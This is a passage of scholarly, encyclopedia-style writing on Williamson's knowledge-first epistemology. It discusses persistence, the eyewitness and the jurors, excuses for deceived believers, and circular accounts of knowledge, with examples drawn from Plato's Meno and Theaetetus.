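Williamson (2015), in *Knowledge and belief*, also thinks that knowledge often survives new evidence that would destroy a mere true belief. Suppose a reporter knocks on a politician's door and nobody answers. Williamson expects her to keep trying longer if she knew that the politician was at home than if she merely had a true belief that he was. Suppose she believed it because she mistook a neighbour's car for the politician's. When the neighbour drives away, she will probably leave, although the politician is upstairs.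 If she had seen him go in, the car's departure would have made no difference. Plato made much the same point in the *Meno* when he said that true opinions run away unless somebody ties them down.

Magnus and Cohen argue that belief explains such actions just as well. A reporter who firmly but wrongly thinks she saw the politician go in may knock for just as long as one who really did. Her persistence seems to depend on how sure she is and why. Knowledge can still be a useful sign of how long a person will persist, because people who know something usually have grounds that later discoveries won't undermine.

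### What does the eyewitness have that the juror lacks?

If knowledge is basic, it may seem that all we can say about Plato's example is that the eyewitness knows and the jurors don't. Li (2021) raises this kind of objection, asking what distinguishes the state of knowing from an accidentally true belief, and argues that the usual externalist answers don't fit well with Williamson's view.

Williamson can reply that some mental states require a particular history. For example, a person can *see* that Callias took the money only if his taking it affects her eyes in the right way. The eyewitness knows because she is in this factive state, which the jurors are not in. Williamson also says that whether someone learns something from a speaker depends partly on whether the speaker knew it. An honest neighbour who saw Callias take the money can therefore give the jurors knowledge that he did, but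 a prosecutor who invents his evidence cannot.

This doesn't explain every case. A juror may believe a neighbour who knows what happened, but only because he loves her voice. To explain why he doesn't know, we have to ask what his belief is based on, or whether he would have believed her if she had been lying. The older theories tried to answer these questions. Williamson admits he has only sketched how his view would account for the importance of causes and justification. He points out that causal theories have to explain the importance of justification too.

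### The deceived believer's excuse

Williamson holds that a belief is fully justified only if it is knowledge. Vicki, the deceived twin in the vat, is therefore not justified in believing that she sees a tree. Williamson says she has an *excuse*, because for all she knows, she does know it. Gettier's Smith is likewise excused but not justified, so on this view Gettier did not describe justified true beliefs that fall short of knowledge.

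Dougherty and Rysiew object to Williamson's view with the case of a hiker who walks past "No Trespassing" signs with a perfectly forged permit. They think it natural to say that the forgery justified her entering, whereas on Williamson's view it only excuses her. But the law gives him some support, since she did enter without permission, even if nobody should punish her for it.

Williamson also attacks the idea that two people must be equally justified whenever they can't tell their situations apart. Suppose an eyewitness watches the theft repeatedly, each time from a metre further away, and never notices the difference one metre makes. If each pair of neighbouring positions had to give her the same justification, she would be as well justified at 200 metres as at one. This is a good argument against that principle, but it doesn't settle Vicki's case, because her experiences are exactly the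 same as her twin's, not just hard to tell apart.

Excuses also seem to cover too much. A juror who has been secretly drugged to believe whatever he hears has an excuse, but he isn't responding sensibly to evidence as Vicki is. Williamson distinguishes three standards: believing only what one knows, being generally disposed to do so, and believing what a person with that disposition would believe in the circumstances. Vicki meets the third, and the drugged juror presumably doesn't. Williamson argues that meeting only the third standard excuses a belief without justifying it, because some plainly unjustified beliefs meet it. Dykstra, in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, replies that those beliefs fail the standard once it is stated carefully, so Williamson needs another argument.

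Madison's *On Justifications and Excuses* rejects this strategy as an answer to the problem of deceived believers, while Littlejohn's *A justification for excuses* defends it against Jessica Brown's criticisms. Part of the dispute is about the word "justified", since both sides can agree that Vicki is reasonable and does not know. But if reasonableness matters in its own right, knowledge-first philosophers still have to explain it.

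### Can a circular account help?

The *Theaetetus* ends (210b–d) without a definition. Theaetetus says he has said more than he had in him, and Socrates concludes that none of it is worth keeping. But Socrates thinks the examination will improve any ideas Theaetetus has later and make him less likely to suppose he knows what he doesn't. The failure is consistent with Williamson's view, but Socrates never says that knowledge is indefinable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, his search assumes that there is such a thing as knowledge. Socrates admits (196d–e) that he and Theaetetus have been saying "we know" and "we don't know" without knowing what knowledge is.

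This admission suggests a milder response to the circularity that defeats the last definition. An account of knowledge that uses the word "knowledge" would be useless to someone who had no idea what knowledge was. But Theaetetus could already see that the jurors lacked it, and a circular account can help someone like him by connecting one case with another. For example, a juror can normally learn who took the money from somebody who knows. This rule uses the idea of knowledge to explain how people get it, but a juror who follows it will ask how the speaker knows, and then how *her* informant knew, until he reaches someone who saw the theft. The regress ends there because seeing the theft does not require another informant.

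Dougherty and Rysiew also accept that knowledge may have no neat definition, but they deny that this makes knowledge more basic than justification. Philosophers could keep studying what makes beliefs reasonable without expecting the answer to define knowledge.

Egré and colleagues hope that adequate reasons can be explained without mentioning knowledge. Their example is a fully formal proof, which a person can check line by line without asking who knows what. But even a circular account of adequacy would help with Gettier's second story, because we can see that Smith's evidence supports a falsehood before deciding whether he knows. It would help less with the driver who sees the one real barn. If his reason supports only truths, we can't tell whether it is adequate until we decide whether he knows that he is looking at a barn.
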